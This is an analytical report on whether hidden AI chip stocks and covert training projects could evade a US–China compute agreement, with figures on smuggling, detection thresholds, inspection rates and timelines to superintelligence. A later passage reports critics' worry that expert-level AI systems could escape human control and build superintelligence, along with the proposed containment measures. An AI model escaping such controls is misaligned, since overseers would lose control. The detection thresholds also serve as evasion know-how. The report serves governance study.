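Koopmanschap and Barten's limit is uncertain because knowing who owns a chip does not prevent the owner from hiding it. A government that wanted to cheat could also take chips from companies whose purchases are on record. The limit also goes out of date quickly, since Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is larger than the entire stock used in the calculation. If 5 per cent of chips still had no traceable owner at the end of 2026, that would be more than 2 million chips.

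Smuggling estimates are a partial check on these figures. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips already smuggled into China is above the top of Scher's range. It is about 3 per cent of the 2025 world stock, twice the AI Futures Project's highest share. But evading export controls is easier than hiding chips from inspectors. Many smuggled chips probably belong to ordinary businesses, whose sellers, technicians and customers know about them, and a government would have to collect them quietly to build a hidden stock. Still, it seems plausible that China could hide a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents if it wanted to cheat on an agreement signed soon. Inspectors would need to find nearly all the smuggled chips, as well as the registered ones, to keep that number in the low tens of thousands.

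### What a small state or private group would need

Smaller actors have no chip industry and usually have few chips to set aside, so their main difficulties are buying chips, powering them and finding people who can use them.

In the two largest smuggling cases in Epoch AI's data, which involve many newer chips, the hardware cost $15,000 to $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's prices. Black-market prices can be up to twice as high. One Chinese broker arranged an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. The table uses this range and assumes about one kilowatt per H100. The last column shows how long the cluster, running at 40 per cent of its peak rate, would take to perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's proposed agreement.

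| H100-equivalents | Cost of hardware | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $15–50 million | 1 MW | 29 days |
| 10,000 | $150–500 million | 10 MW | 3 days |
| 100,000 | $1.5–5 billion | 100 MW | 7 hours |

The costs leave out buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which has 81,000 H100-equivalents, cost about $6.4 billion in total, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. It also needs 170 megawatts, about twice as much power per H100-equivalent as the table assumes. An actor that could get only Chinese chips would therefore need a larger budget and power supply.

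About 100 chips would fit in a shipping container. A wealthy person or a large criminal organisation could afford 1,000, which would need about as much cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 10,000 fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs a large cooling plant and a power connection arranged with an electricity company. A cluster of 100,000 would be on the scale of one of China's largest data centres. Few private groups could pay for that, though a rich small state could.

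Buyers need more than money, because large orders can draw scrutiny. The broker's order for 2,400 H100s, placed on behalf of a Chinese electrical appliance company, was so large that Nvidia required a site inspection. But a cloud company can buy huge numbers of chips without seeming unusual. Megaspeed had existed for about two years when reporters found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. A small state or private company could make similar purchases openly before an agreement and refuse to declare them afterwards. Once the agreement took effect, buyers would have to rely on theft or on a black market that several governments were trying to close.

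Renting avoids most of these costs, and a group that needs chips for only a month has little reason to buy them. But the cloud company can see who is paying and can cut off access. MIRI's proposal would also put large clusters under inspection, whether rented or owned.

Staff numbers are harder to estimate than money or power. About 2,000 chips could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in two months. Judging by the sizes of DeepSeek's team and the Meta team that copied GPT-3, an actor with 1,000 to 2,000 chips might need about a dozen specialists to repeat a known method, and perhaps a couple of hundred to build a competitive model. Larger clusters also need some of the few engineers who have run one before. A drug cartel could probably find the money for 10,000 chips more easily than it could recruit the staff to use them, although some researchers might accept an offer if a ban had ended their legal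 careers.

### How long would hidden chips last?

Chips eventually break, and a hidden project cannot send them back to the manufacturer. Scher expects the number of unmonitored chips to shrink for this reason, but knows of no good estimates of how quickly AI chips wear out. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is a running total of chips that have arrived, including any that have since failed.

The failure rate makes a large difference over a long agreement. If 5 per cent of a stock of 100,000 chips fail each year, about 60,000 still work after ten years. At 10 per cent a year, about 35,000 still work, and at 20 per cent only about 11,000 do. Current evidence cannot show whether 60,000 or 11,000 is more likely. A project could slow the decline by running its chips less, keeping some as spares or taking working parts from broken machines.

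Hidden chips also become outdated, but this matters less to a secret project than to a business. Companies replace old chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but a state that cannot buy newer chips will keep the old ones as long as they work. Epoch AI and CNAS both estimate that smugglers were still bringing A100s into China in 2024, four years after Nvidia introduced that chip. An H100 hidden in 2022 would still be about twice as fast as the best chip Huawei makes today.

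Chip failures offer little protection unless research also slows almost to a stop, because better algorithms can more than make up for the lost chips. If algorithms improve by a factor of *a* and a share *f* of the chips fails each year, the hidden stock's effective capacity is multiplied by *a* × (1 − *f*) each year. At the restricted rate of 1.5 that Rahman assumed, the stock becomes less capable only if more than a third of its chips fail every year. If a ban on research held progress to 10 per cent a year, the threshold would be just over 9 per cent.

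The stock must also stay cut off from new supplies. A project with 10,000 chips that loses 10 per cent of them a year needs only 1,000 replacements a year, and several of the smuggling operations on Epoch AI's list each allegedly moved more than that.

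## How soon would a hidden project be found?

Hidden chips are useful only if nobody finds them in time. Breakout time, which is how long a secret project needs to build a dangerous system, therefore means little without an estimate of how long detection takes. Suppose a project needs three years. If inspectors usually find such projects within a year, other governments have at least two years to respond, but if the search takes four years, they learn of the project after it has succeeded.

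Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a chip limit into three tasks: watching known data centres, making sure new chips go only to those data centres, and finding hidden sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, because as algorithms improve, a dangerous project needs fewer chips, and a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building.

### What size of site can each method find?

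Sales records usually show who bought a chip but not where it is. Epoch AI traced most of the world's AI chips to their owners but has located the buildings that hold only 15 per cent of them. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments that can demand delivery records should do better. Records also show how many chips inspectors should expect to find, which is how the shortfall at Megaspeed was discovered.

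Analysts identify data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans around a building to estimate its power use and then its computing capacity. Official and commercial lists of data centres vary in completeness, so FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check.

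The method works well for sites down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The cooling plant at a site of that size stands out, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. One automated classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. The table shows how the signs fade as sites get smaller, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, assuming nobody is trying to hide the site.

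| H100-equivalents | Power | Seen from above | Seen in electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for the building's size | Comparable to several hundred known data centres, and to some factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Comparable to thousands of data centres, cold stores and large hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | Comparable to millions of medium-sized businesses |

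Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden, undiscovered cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their 10,000 figure for satellite detection comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Other technical methods are more useful for checking a suspicion than for searching a country. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect cooling machinery, even underground, but someone has to place them near the right building. Intercepting communications may reveal little, because most of an ordinary training run's data traffic stays inside the data centre.

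Human sources can expose a hidden project however small its site is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) includes spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews among the methods that governments could use within a year. The chance of exposure rises with the number of people who know about the project. If each insider had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 20 insiders would have an 18 per cent chance of exposure that year, and one with 200 would have an 87 per cent chance. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and the true figure depends on whether informants expect prison or a reward and a safe place to go.

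### Searching through the power grid

Parshall asks whether electricity data could reveal a site with just 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's proposed agreement would leave unregistered. Each chip and its share of the server draw about one kilowatt, and cooling adds roughly 60 per cent, so the site draws about 26 kilowatts. That is roughly what 20 American households use, so the site is unlikely to be in a home. Some utilities already look for much smaller loads. Court filings suggest that Sacramento's utility helped police look for cannabis growers by reporting customers who averaged more than about 3.8 kilowatts.

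An average of 26 kilowatts is less unusual for a business. Of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, about 943,000 average more than 25 kilowatts. But most businesses use far more power by day than by night, while a training site runs around the clock. The load factor, which is average use divided by peak use, is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a training site. In a sample of 796 metered buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a model of the national building stock, almost none did. A training site with its own meter would therefore stand out, and inspectors could visit the few ordinary businesses that look similar.

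Utilities can also look for the moment when a site switches on. At a substation meter carrying about one megawatt, ordinary daytime changes of 30 to 53 kilowatts can hide a 26-kilowatt step, but at night the step is seven to eight times larger than the background variation. But false alarms are a problem. Parshall tested a more sensitive detector, which looks for the regular pulse of a training run, and set it to give about one false alarm a day on each line. At that rate, the roughly 200,000 local supply lines in the United States would produce six million false alarms a month.

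A hidden site is harder to find if it shares an electricity meter with a much larger business. Parshall assumes that electricity data would expose any site using more than a fifth of its host's power, and that only a physical inspection would find one using less. Under that rule, about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 chips. The assumption is somewhat optimistic, because a very simple screen, which flagged customers whose monthly use rose by a fifth and stayed up, missed 17 to 26 per cent of the sites it should have caught. Allowing for those misses roughly doubles the number of inspections needed.

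The best precedent comes from British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates from police records that the stolen power supplied around 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and later used about 9,000 measuring points to compare the power entering each local line with the total that customers on that line paid for. BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

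That took several years, though, and before the smart meters the utility was catching perhaps a tenth of the sites each year. The line-by-line comparison began only in late 2014, when theft had already been falling for two years, so it contributed little to the early gains. It also finds only electricity that nobody pays for, so it would miss a hidden AI project that paid its bills.

Searches for illegal cryptocurrency mines are a closer match, because a mine is also a room full of chips running day and night. One Russian report says that finding a mine takes several weeks to several months. China banned mining in 2021 and ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use. The country's measured share of Bitcoin mining fell to almost nothing in August but returned to 22 per cent in September, which researchers at Cambridge took as a sign of significant underground mining. The government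 had evidently missed many machines, even though it was determined to find them and had full access to its own grid.

### Why the search has a two-year target

Parshall wants inspectors to find a hidden training run within two years, because a longer run would not be worth starting. The reasoning comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. A developer with a fixed budget wants to finish training by a deadline T and has to choose a time s to buy chips and begin. Starting early leaves more time to train, while starting late allows the developer to buy better chips. If the computing speed a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the run performs a number of operations proportional to

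e^(g·s) × (T − s)

This is largest when T − s = 1/g. A developer who trains for longer than 1/g years would have done better to wait and start with newer chips. Better algorithms and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, so the general formula for the longest worthwhile run is

L = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three rates are for hardware, software and investment, and each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Counting only hardware, Sevilla and colleagues got 3.6 years. With software included, they got 1.2 years. Epoch AI later updated the second figure to 8.6 months, because it now estimates faster progress in algorithms.

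For a world under an agreement, Parshall combines Rahman's restricted rates for chips and algorithms with spending growth of 3 per cent a year. The three rates add up to 0.49, so the longest worthwhile run is about 740 days.

Two years is a reasonable planning figure, but not a fixed limit. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* tested the formula on real training runs. A reply there defends the formula as an upper bound of about a year at recent rates of progress. The reply also accepts that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, though a secret project has no market share to lose.

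The formula also implies that a ban on research could make it worthwhile for a hidden project to train for longer on fewer chips. If the ban held algorithmic progress to 10 per cent a year instead of the 50 per cent Rahman assumed, and the other rates stayed the same, the longest worthwhile run would be about five and a half years. Inspectors would have more time to search, but they would be looking for a smaller project, because it could do the same training with little more than a third of the chips.

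### A run of 10^27 FLOP

Parshall works through a run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4, to be finished within those 740 days. An H100 performs at most 1.979×10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, and 740 days is about 6.39×10^7 seconds. If the chips average 40 per cent of their peak rate, the number required is

10^27 / (1.979×10^15 × 0.4 × 6.39×10^7) ≈ 19,800

At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they draw about 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 homes.

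This is close to a minimum, because it assumes that every chip works without interruption for two years. If chips were out of use a tenth of the time, the project would need 22,000. If the chips averaged 30 per cent of their peak rate instead of 40, it would need 26,400 chips and 42 megawatts. Many developers still train partly or wholly in 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at half the speed of 8-bit. A run entirely in 16-bit would need about 39,600 chips and 63 megawatts at 40 per cent of the peak rate, or roughly 53,000 chips and 84 megawatts at 30 per cent.

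All of these are well above the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. A host would have to use at least 150 megawatts to keep even the smallest version below a fifth of its load. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much, and they are places such as refineries, steel mills and chip factories, which already report much of their energy use and output. In a country that admits inspectors, hiding a run of this size in one building looks nearly impossible.

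### When the training is spread over many sites

A developer might instead divide the run among many small sites. In ordinary training, all the chips work on one copy of the model and exchange updates constantly, so they need to be close together. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy and the sites combine their results from time to time. Nobody has published a frontier run that worked this way, and it is uncertain how much efficiency would be lost at that scale. Parshall relies on a simulation by Rahman, which suggests that the loss is usually small unless the sites have little memory and slow connections.

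Small sites are individually hard to find, but the project needs many of them, and inspectors may have to find only one. Suppose inspectors visit a fraction f of the possible hosts, chosen at random, and always recognise a hidden site when they see it. The chance that they miss all S sites is

(1 − f)^S

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 131 sites with 16 chips each. Inspecting 2.3 per cent of the 235,000 possible hosts gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these sites. That is about 5,300 visits over two years, or 2,650 a year. The United States carries out about 30,000 workplace safety inspections a year.

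The table gives the number of inspections needed each year for a 95 per cent chance of discovery within two years. The last column covers inspectors who don't know what size of site to look for.

| Training compute | 16-chip sites | Inspections a year | If half of visits miss the site | If the size is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 48,200 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 5,300 | 6,700 |
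| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 534 | 804 |

The search works best against the largest runs, which is a serious weakness if algorithms keep improving, because future dangerous runs may be small. Kimi K2.5 already matched Grok 4 with less training compute than the smallest run in the table. By the same formula, a run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would need only two of these sites, and inspectors would have to make about 90,000 visits a year to find one of them.

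The need for people makes a scattered project easier to expose. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs a technician's visit about once a year, so 131 sites would need one or two full-time technicians. Every host also has electricians, building staff and internet suppliers who might notice an unusual installation.

MIRI changed its proposed agreement in April 2026 to address distributed training. The original draft already prohibited networks of small clusters working together, but it required registration only above 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, so the owner of a smaller cluster could deny that it was part of a network. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI announced a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

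Each site has to hold a full copy of the model, so a cap on memory limits the model's size, and a smaller model needs more training to reach the same ability. MIRI estimates that the new rule nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. In Parshall's figures, the rule is a strong defence against a secret frontier run but does almost nothing to prevent a small one. With 16-chip sites, the memory limit raises the number of sites needed for 10^27 FLOP from 1,313 to almost 34,000. For 10^26 FLOP it raises the number from 131 to 298, and for 10^25 only from 13 to 15.

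Others are less confident that chip limits can remain effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs by physical means. It cites research in which large-scale training needed only a hundredth of the usual communication speed between chips.

### What if a government is hiding the project?

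Parshall's results assume that inspectors can trust the electricity data and enter buildings. Those assumptions fit a government looking for a private group on its own territory, but not the United States looking for a secret Chinese project, or the reverse, where the suspect state may control the meters, the utility and the inspectors' movements. The study also leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, while some naval reactors produce up to a few hundred.

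Surveillance flights, power records and inspections all require permission, unlike satellites. MIRI's proposal would give the United States and China the right to demand inspections, at random or at a site they suspect. Nobody has tried this for AI. The precedents in the grid study involve cannabis growers and cryptocurrency miners, who had far less money and protection than a state's secret programme would. Parshall discloses that AI wrote the study's appendices, which detail those cases and give the calculations for inspections that fail to detect a hidden project.

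Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have studied hidden projects closely, but a follow-up to their *Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about them and differing intuitions within the team. It calls for more research on how to prevent, deter and detect such projects, and describes the problem as very tractable.

A state or company could do forbidden work inside a known data centre. Inspectors could not detect this from satellite images or a high electricity bill, so they would have to establish what the chips are doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model one way to do this from an external power meter. A training run repeats the same steps, so its power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm, unlike the power draw from answering users' questions. They tested the method on simulated power data, so its accuracy in a working data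 centre is still unknown.

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control known sites by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning declared work. If doubts remained, they could shut the whole site down. This is plausible if inspectors have permanent access and the authority to cut the power, but a government may refuse both. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the access needed to check a data centre also exposes secrets. The same chips may serve a company's customers, its research and an intelligence agency, and an inspector who measures their use can learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

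In the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley expects AI talks to be harder in one respect, because better analysis helps inspectors detect cheating but also lets them infer more secrets from the same data. The inspected state then restricts access, so the other side has more doubt and asks for more access.

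### Discovery after the model exists

Daley argues that a detection system gives no warning if it finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. Inspectors can seize a building full of chips, but they cannot be sure of finding every copy of the model. Daley therefore wants monitoring to continue throughout training, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

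A weakness of the grid study's two-year target is that it counts a discovery on the last day of training as a success, though some discoveries would come much sooner. If inspections began on the same day as a 10^26 FLOP run spread over 131 sites, 2,650 visits a year would give an even chance of finding a site within about six months. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, inspectors would need about 10,600 visits a year, four times as many. For the same chance with the 10^25 FLOP run, they would need more than 96,000 visits a year.

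The required chance of discovery also depends on what the cheater hopes to gain. In a standard model of inspections that Parshall uses, a rational actor cheats if the chance of getting caught is below

gain / (gain + penalty)

A 95 per cent chance of getting caught therefore deters anyone who values success at less than 19 times the penalty. A government that believed superintelligence would decide the future of the world might value success more highly than that. The model also assumes that getting caught takes away the gain, which is true only if the inspectors arrive before training ends.

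## How long would a hidden project need to reach superintelligence?

A hidden project that escapes inspectors for two years could finish one long training run. Superintelligence would probably take many runs, along with research that no leading developer had completed. The most detailed published estimate, from the AI Futures Project, is that a hidden project would need somewhat more than a decade. Followers trail the frontier by only months today, so this estimate assumes that a deal would greatly change their position. The estimate depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve during the deal and how close the leaders were to superintelligence when they stopped.

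### The scenario behind the estimate

The estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the July 2026 scenario that lays out Plan A. The team calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays it to 2040. They trace nearly all AI chips, move them into data centres that both countries can inspect, and have the system fully working by early 2030.

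Legal development then resumes under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at "top-expert-dominating AI", which outperforms the best human experts and works faster and more cheaply. They spend the remaining years learning how to make superintelligence safe.

Under a plan called total research transparency, companies would keep their model weights private but have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let both countries take their time without fearing that the other is cutting corners.

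Hidden projects are one reason the delay cannot last indefinitely. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that the two governments must get what they want from the deal before a hidden project could succeed.

### From hidden chips to a date

The AI Futures Project describes its full model in a supplement on covert projects. Its members have also summarized the argument in replies to readers, with enough numbers to reconstruct it roughly.

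AI research uses around half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario's world. A hidden Chinese project would have only about 1.5 million by the team's median estimate, or 500,000 in one branch of the scenario. Even 500,000 is a lot of compute by today's standards, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in a month.

The team says a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that a leading laboratory had before the deal. If that thirtieth is the median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the laboratory had about 45 million, and the smaller project in the branch has a ninetieth of the laboratory's total.

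One reader worked out from the branch that the hidden project would reach top-expert-dominating AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The reader asked why the project would need more than ten years to do what the leaders would have done in one. AI Futures Project members did not dispute the dates. They replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the hidden project has far less of it.

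A hidden project could also read all the research that legal companies publish, so the scenario's governments want most legal progress to come from adding chips rather than from better algorithms. A secret team can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. By 2032 the United States alone may have up to 5 billion H100-equivalents, ten thousand times as many as the project in the branch. Regulators also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training environments or methods that work only at very large scale.

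By the mid-2030s, a hidden project could use legal AI systems to do its research. To counter this, the scenario's plan calls for monitoring what people use the strongest models for. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, notes that only weaker models, running on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, would give consumers a firm guarantee that nobody keeps records of their use. The critique objects to so much surveillance, but the cap also limits how much unmonitored help a hidden project could get.

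In Alexander's account, a hidden project would take "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion. The team sees around a 10 per cent chance that such a project reaches top-expert-dominating AI undetected before 2040, and about a 50 per cent chance that the deal itself collapses or badly degrades by then.

The 10 per cent is the chance that the project is fast enough and also stays hidden. The team thinks inspectors would very probably find a project of this size. It also gives about two-to-one odds that expert-level AI would produce reliable lie detectors, which would make secrets harder to keep. A reader discussing a stricter plan put the chance that spies would expose a hidden project at over 70 per cent. If 30 per cent of such projects escaped detection, a 10 per cent chance of success would mean that about one in three of those was fast enough to finish by 2040. A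 government that trusts its inspectors less than the team does should therefore assume a risk above 10 per cent.

### What rate of progress gives a decade?

The waiting-time formula gives a rough check on these dates. A hidden project cannot buy better chips, so its wait is ln(C/K) / ln(a). Here C/K is the ratio of the compute that superintelligence needs to the compute the project has, and *a* includes improvements copied from published research.

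If the leading laboratory already had enough compute for superintelligence when the deal began, the gap is thirtyfold. But the laboratory was probably about a year short. Leaders' effective compute now grows about fifteenfold a year, so another year at that pace would make the gap 450-fold. The table shows how long a hidden project would need in each case.

| Algorithmic progress that reaches the project | Yearly factor | Wait with a 30-fold gap | Wait with a 450-fold gap |
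|---|---|---|---|
| Research almost stops | 1.2 | 18.7 years | 33.5 years |
| About a third of today's pace | 1.4 | 10.1 years | 18.2 years |
| Half of today's pace | 1.73 | 6.2 years | 11.1 years |
| Today's pace, by the most widely used estimate | 3 | 3.1 years | 5.6 years |
| Today's pace, by Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 1.5 years | 2.7 years |

A ten-year wait requires the algorithms available to the hidden project to improve by a factor of 1.4 a year with the smaller gap, or about 1.8 with the larger one. The reader's date of 2044 for the project with 500,000 H100-equivalents implies similar rates. The published estimate therefore seems to assume improvement of 40 to 80 per cent a year, while most estimates of today's rate are threefold a year or higher.

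AI Futures Project gave another example that implies a similar rate, in a reply about what might happen if the world shut down AI development entirely. It imagined a secret project with 100,000 chips improving its algorithms by one or two orders of magnitude between 2030 and 2040, or 26 to 58 per cent a year. Under Plan A, a hidden project would have more chips and could also read public research, so it should progress faster. A rate of 1.4 looks too low for such a project, but 1.8 is plausible if regulators do slow the field.

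The number of hidden chips matters less than the rate of progress. At these rates, tripling the number of chips would save two to three years. Going from the bottom of the team's range (200,000 H100-equivalents) to the top (2.8 million) would save four and a half to eight years. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and could not be replaced, a project that would otherwise take ten years would take 13 to 15.

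Ordinary devices could not easily fill the gap. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another of Alexander's essays, gives the team's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers. The largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. The decade-long estimate therefore applies to a state that set chips aside in advance. Most other actors would need much longer or could not succeed at all.

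### Starting the deal later

In the scenario, governments start the deal about a year before AI can fully automate coding. The team says an earlier start would be safer still, and that hidden projects would be much more worrying if the deal began only once coding was automated.

The closer the leaders were to superintelligence when they stopped, the less the hidden project has left to do. Suppose its algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year. The formula then gives a wait of 15 years if the leaders were two years away, just over ten years if they were one year away, and about seven years if they were three months away.

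That calculation understates the danger, because the project would also begin with better AI systems. It could run automated programmers on its own chips and would need fewer human experts, who might reveal the project. If those systems let it improve its algorithms threefold a year, the wait would fall from seven years to less than four.

The deal in the scenario may come too late by the team's own forecasts. In a July 2026 interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a median forecast of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research. That is a year before the scenario's controls are fully in place. The team chose a slower timeline for the scenario, so anyone who accepts Kokotajlo's forecast should expect a hidden project to need much less than a decade, unless governments act sooner.

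### Do published ideas reach hidden projects?

The scenario shows how hard it would be to keep dangerous ideas from a secret project. In 2031, a Chinese company finds early evidence that a model could keep learning on the job from small amounts of data. The discovery would be worth a lot of money, but also "a huge gift" to any covert project. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban.

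By then, companies and non-profits all over the world have read about the result, and a hidden project could have too. The ban stops legal companies from developing the idea further, so the hidden project would have to do that work alone. That would slow it down, but it could still use what the company has published.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues from this case that the plan has no real procedure for settling disputes, so the outcome depends on which government has more bargaining power. Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that handling disputes case by case is still better than the present situation. That may be true, but during each month of bargaining, legal companies continue to improve a dangerous method that a hidden project could use.

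A reader made a similar criticism with a hypothetical example. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and its model then seems subtly smarter. American regulators have only 200 staff, who are also handling other complaints, and several other companies copy the method before the regulators can negotiate with India. The reader doubted that such a regulatory system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. Under the formula, a hidden project would need about six to eleven years if today's threefold rate were halved, so the published estimate of a decade would still hold only if the larger gap is right.

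The team also hopes that transparency will discourage companies from looking for better algorithms, since their rivals could use whatever they found. Critics replied that companies would still gain from being first, and that the freedom to publish attracts researchers. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, discussed this on a podcast. According to the host, he found the point about researchers compelling and accepted that slowing the research would fall mostly to regulators. Yet in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team says that regulators would ban "egregiously dangerous" research directions. Many smaller improvements would presumably stay legal and public, and enough of them would add up to a large gain for a hidden project.

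The team preferred full publication to letting companies publish redacted research, protecting algorithms with security strong enough to resist a major state, or stopping new training altogether. Full publication would let outside researchers check companies' safety claims, although algorithms would probably leak to covert projects.

One reader proposed restricting research to people with security clearances, with China and the United States each keeping officials permanently in the other's laboratories. Another pointed out that both governments would then learn of any very efficient new algorithm and could run it secretly. These restrictions would keep ideas from a private group more effectively than from the two governments best able to hide chips.

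### What if a new method needs far fewer chips?

A single discovery could shorten the time a hidden project needs much more than a steady leak of small improvements would. One reader argued that regulating large data centres is not enough, because researchers will probably discover and publish a method that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader cited Byrnes's prediction of a brain-like method.

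Defenders of the estimate reply that sudden improvements that work with little compute have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests they are hard to find. Defenders also see no reason Plan A would bring such a discovery closer. Another reader thought the worry was overstated because about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, a figure close to that of Gundlach and colleagues.

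The argument about scale gives much stronger grounds for ruling out a small laboratory than a state with hundreds of thousands of chips. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could work at far larger scales than the 2023 training runs for which early Transformers offered an estimated 352-fold saving. Another discovery that big would close a thirtyfold gap and reduce a 450-fold gap to about 1.3-fold. A large but familiar kind of breakthrough would therefore be enough for the hidden project, even if the method could not run on a desktop computer. Under total research transparency, the project might read about such a breakthrough in a published paper.

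Better hardware might have the same effect. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog claimed that analogue computers, which use physical processes to do calculations directly, could be a million to ten billion times more efficient than today's chips and would start to spread between 2030 and 2035. The commenter gave no evidence for the gain or the dates. Even a small fraction of that gain would undermine the estimate, though, because the estimate is based on the assumption that a secret project can't get better chips than those hidden in 2029.

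### Could anyone contain the legal AI systems?

Some critics think legal AI systems are a bigger danger than any secret project. One reader argued that millions of AI systems as capable as the best human experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, regardless of regulation. The reader called a million digital copies of a mind like John von Neumann's "an apocalyptic event".

The team asked who would build the superintelligence. Legal research would be public and closely regulated, while an illegal project would have few chips and could not use the legal expert-level systems without monitors noticing. The critic's point was instead that the AI systems would escape human control and build the superintelligence themselves.

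Plan A relies on physical and digital security to prevent that. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. Guards would search people for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Kokotajlo told another sceptic that if these controls did not work on expert-level AI, governments should pause at a lower level.

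The estimate for hidden projects also depends on this security. A project that stole the weights of an expert-level model in 2036 would not have to build one, and could use hundreds of thousands of chips to run automated researchers. It might then reach superintelligence within a few years. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the team expects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's compute. Spreading AI this widely keeps any one company or government from dominating the rest, but a thief would need to find a weakness at only one of the ten companies.

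Nobody has tested such controls on AI systems of that ability. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. That figure covers every way the plan could go wrong, including a failure to contain legal AI.

### Would a government think it worth trying?

The scenario puts a covert project's chance of success at less than 10 per cent and concludes that a government would not find it worth attempting. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog replied that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China would benefit from signing the deal even if its secret project never succeeded, and might as well run one.

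The commenter seems right that a low chance of success is not enough to deter a government. The government faces a penalty only if inspectors discover the project. If the project is merely too slow, the government just wastes some chips and staff time. Even if every failure were due to discovery, a 10 per cent chance of success would still be attractive to a government that valued superintelligence at more than nine times the penalty.

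Others doubt that either government would try. One reader argued that leaders frightened enough to sign such a deal would be too frightened of superintelligence to build it in secret. Another replied that fear would lead the countries to agree on a stricter limit, but that each would still be tempted to exceed it slightly, because more powerful AI could bring an advantage.

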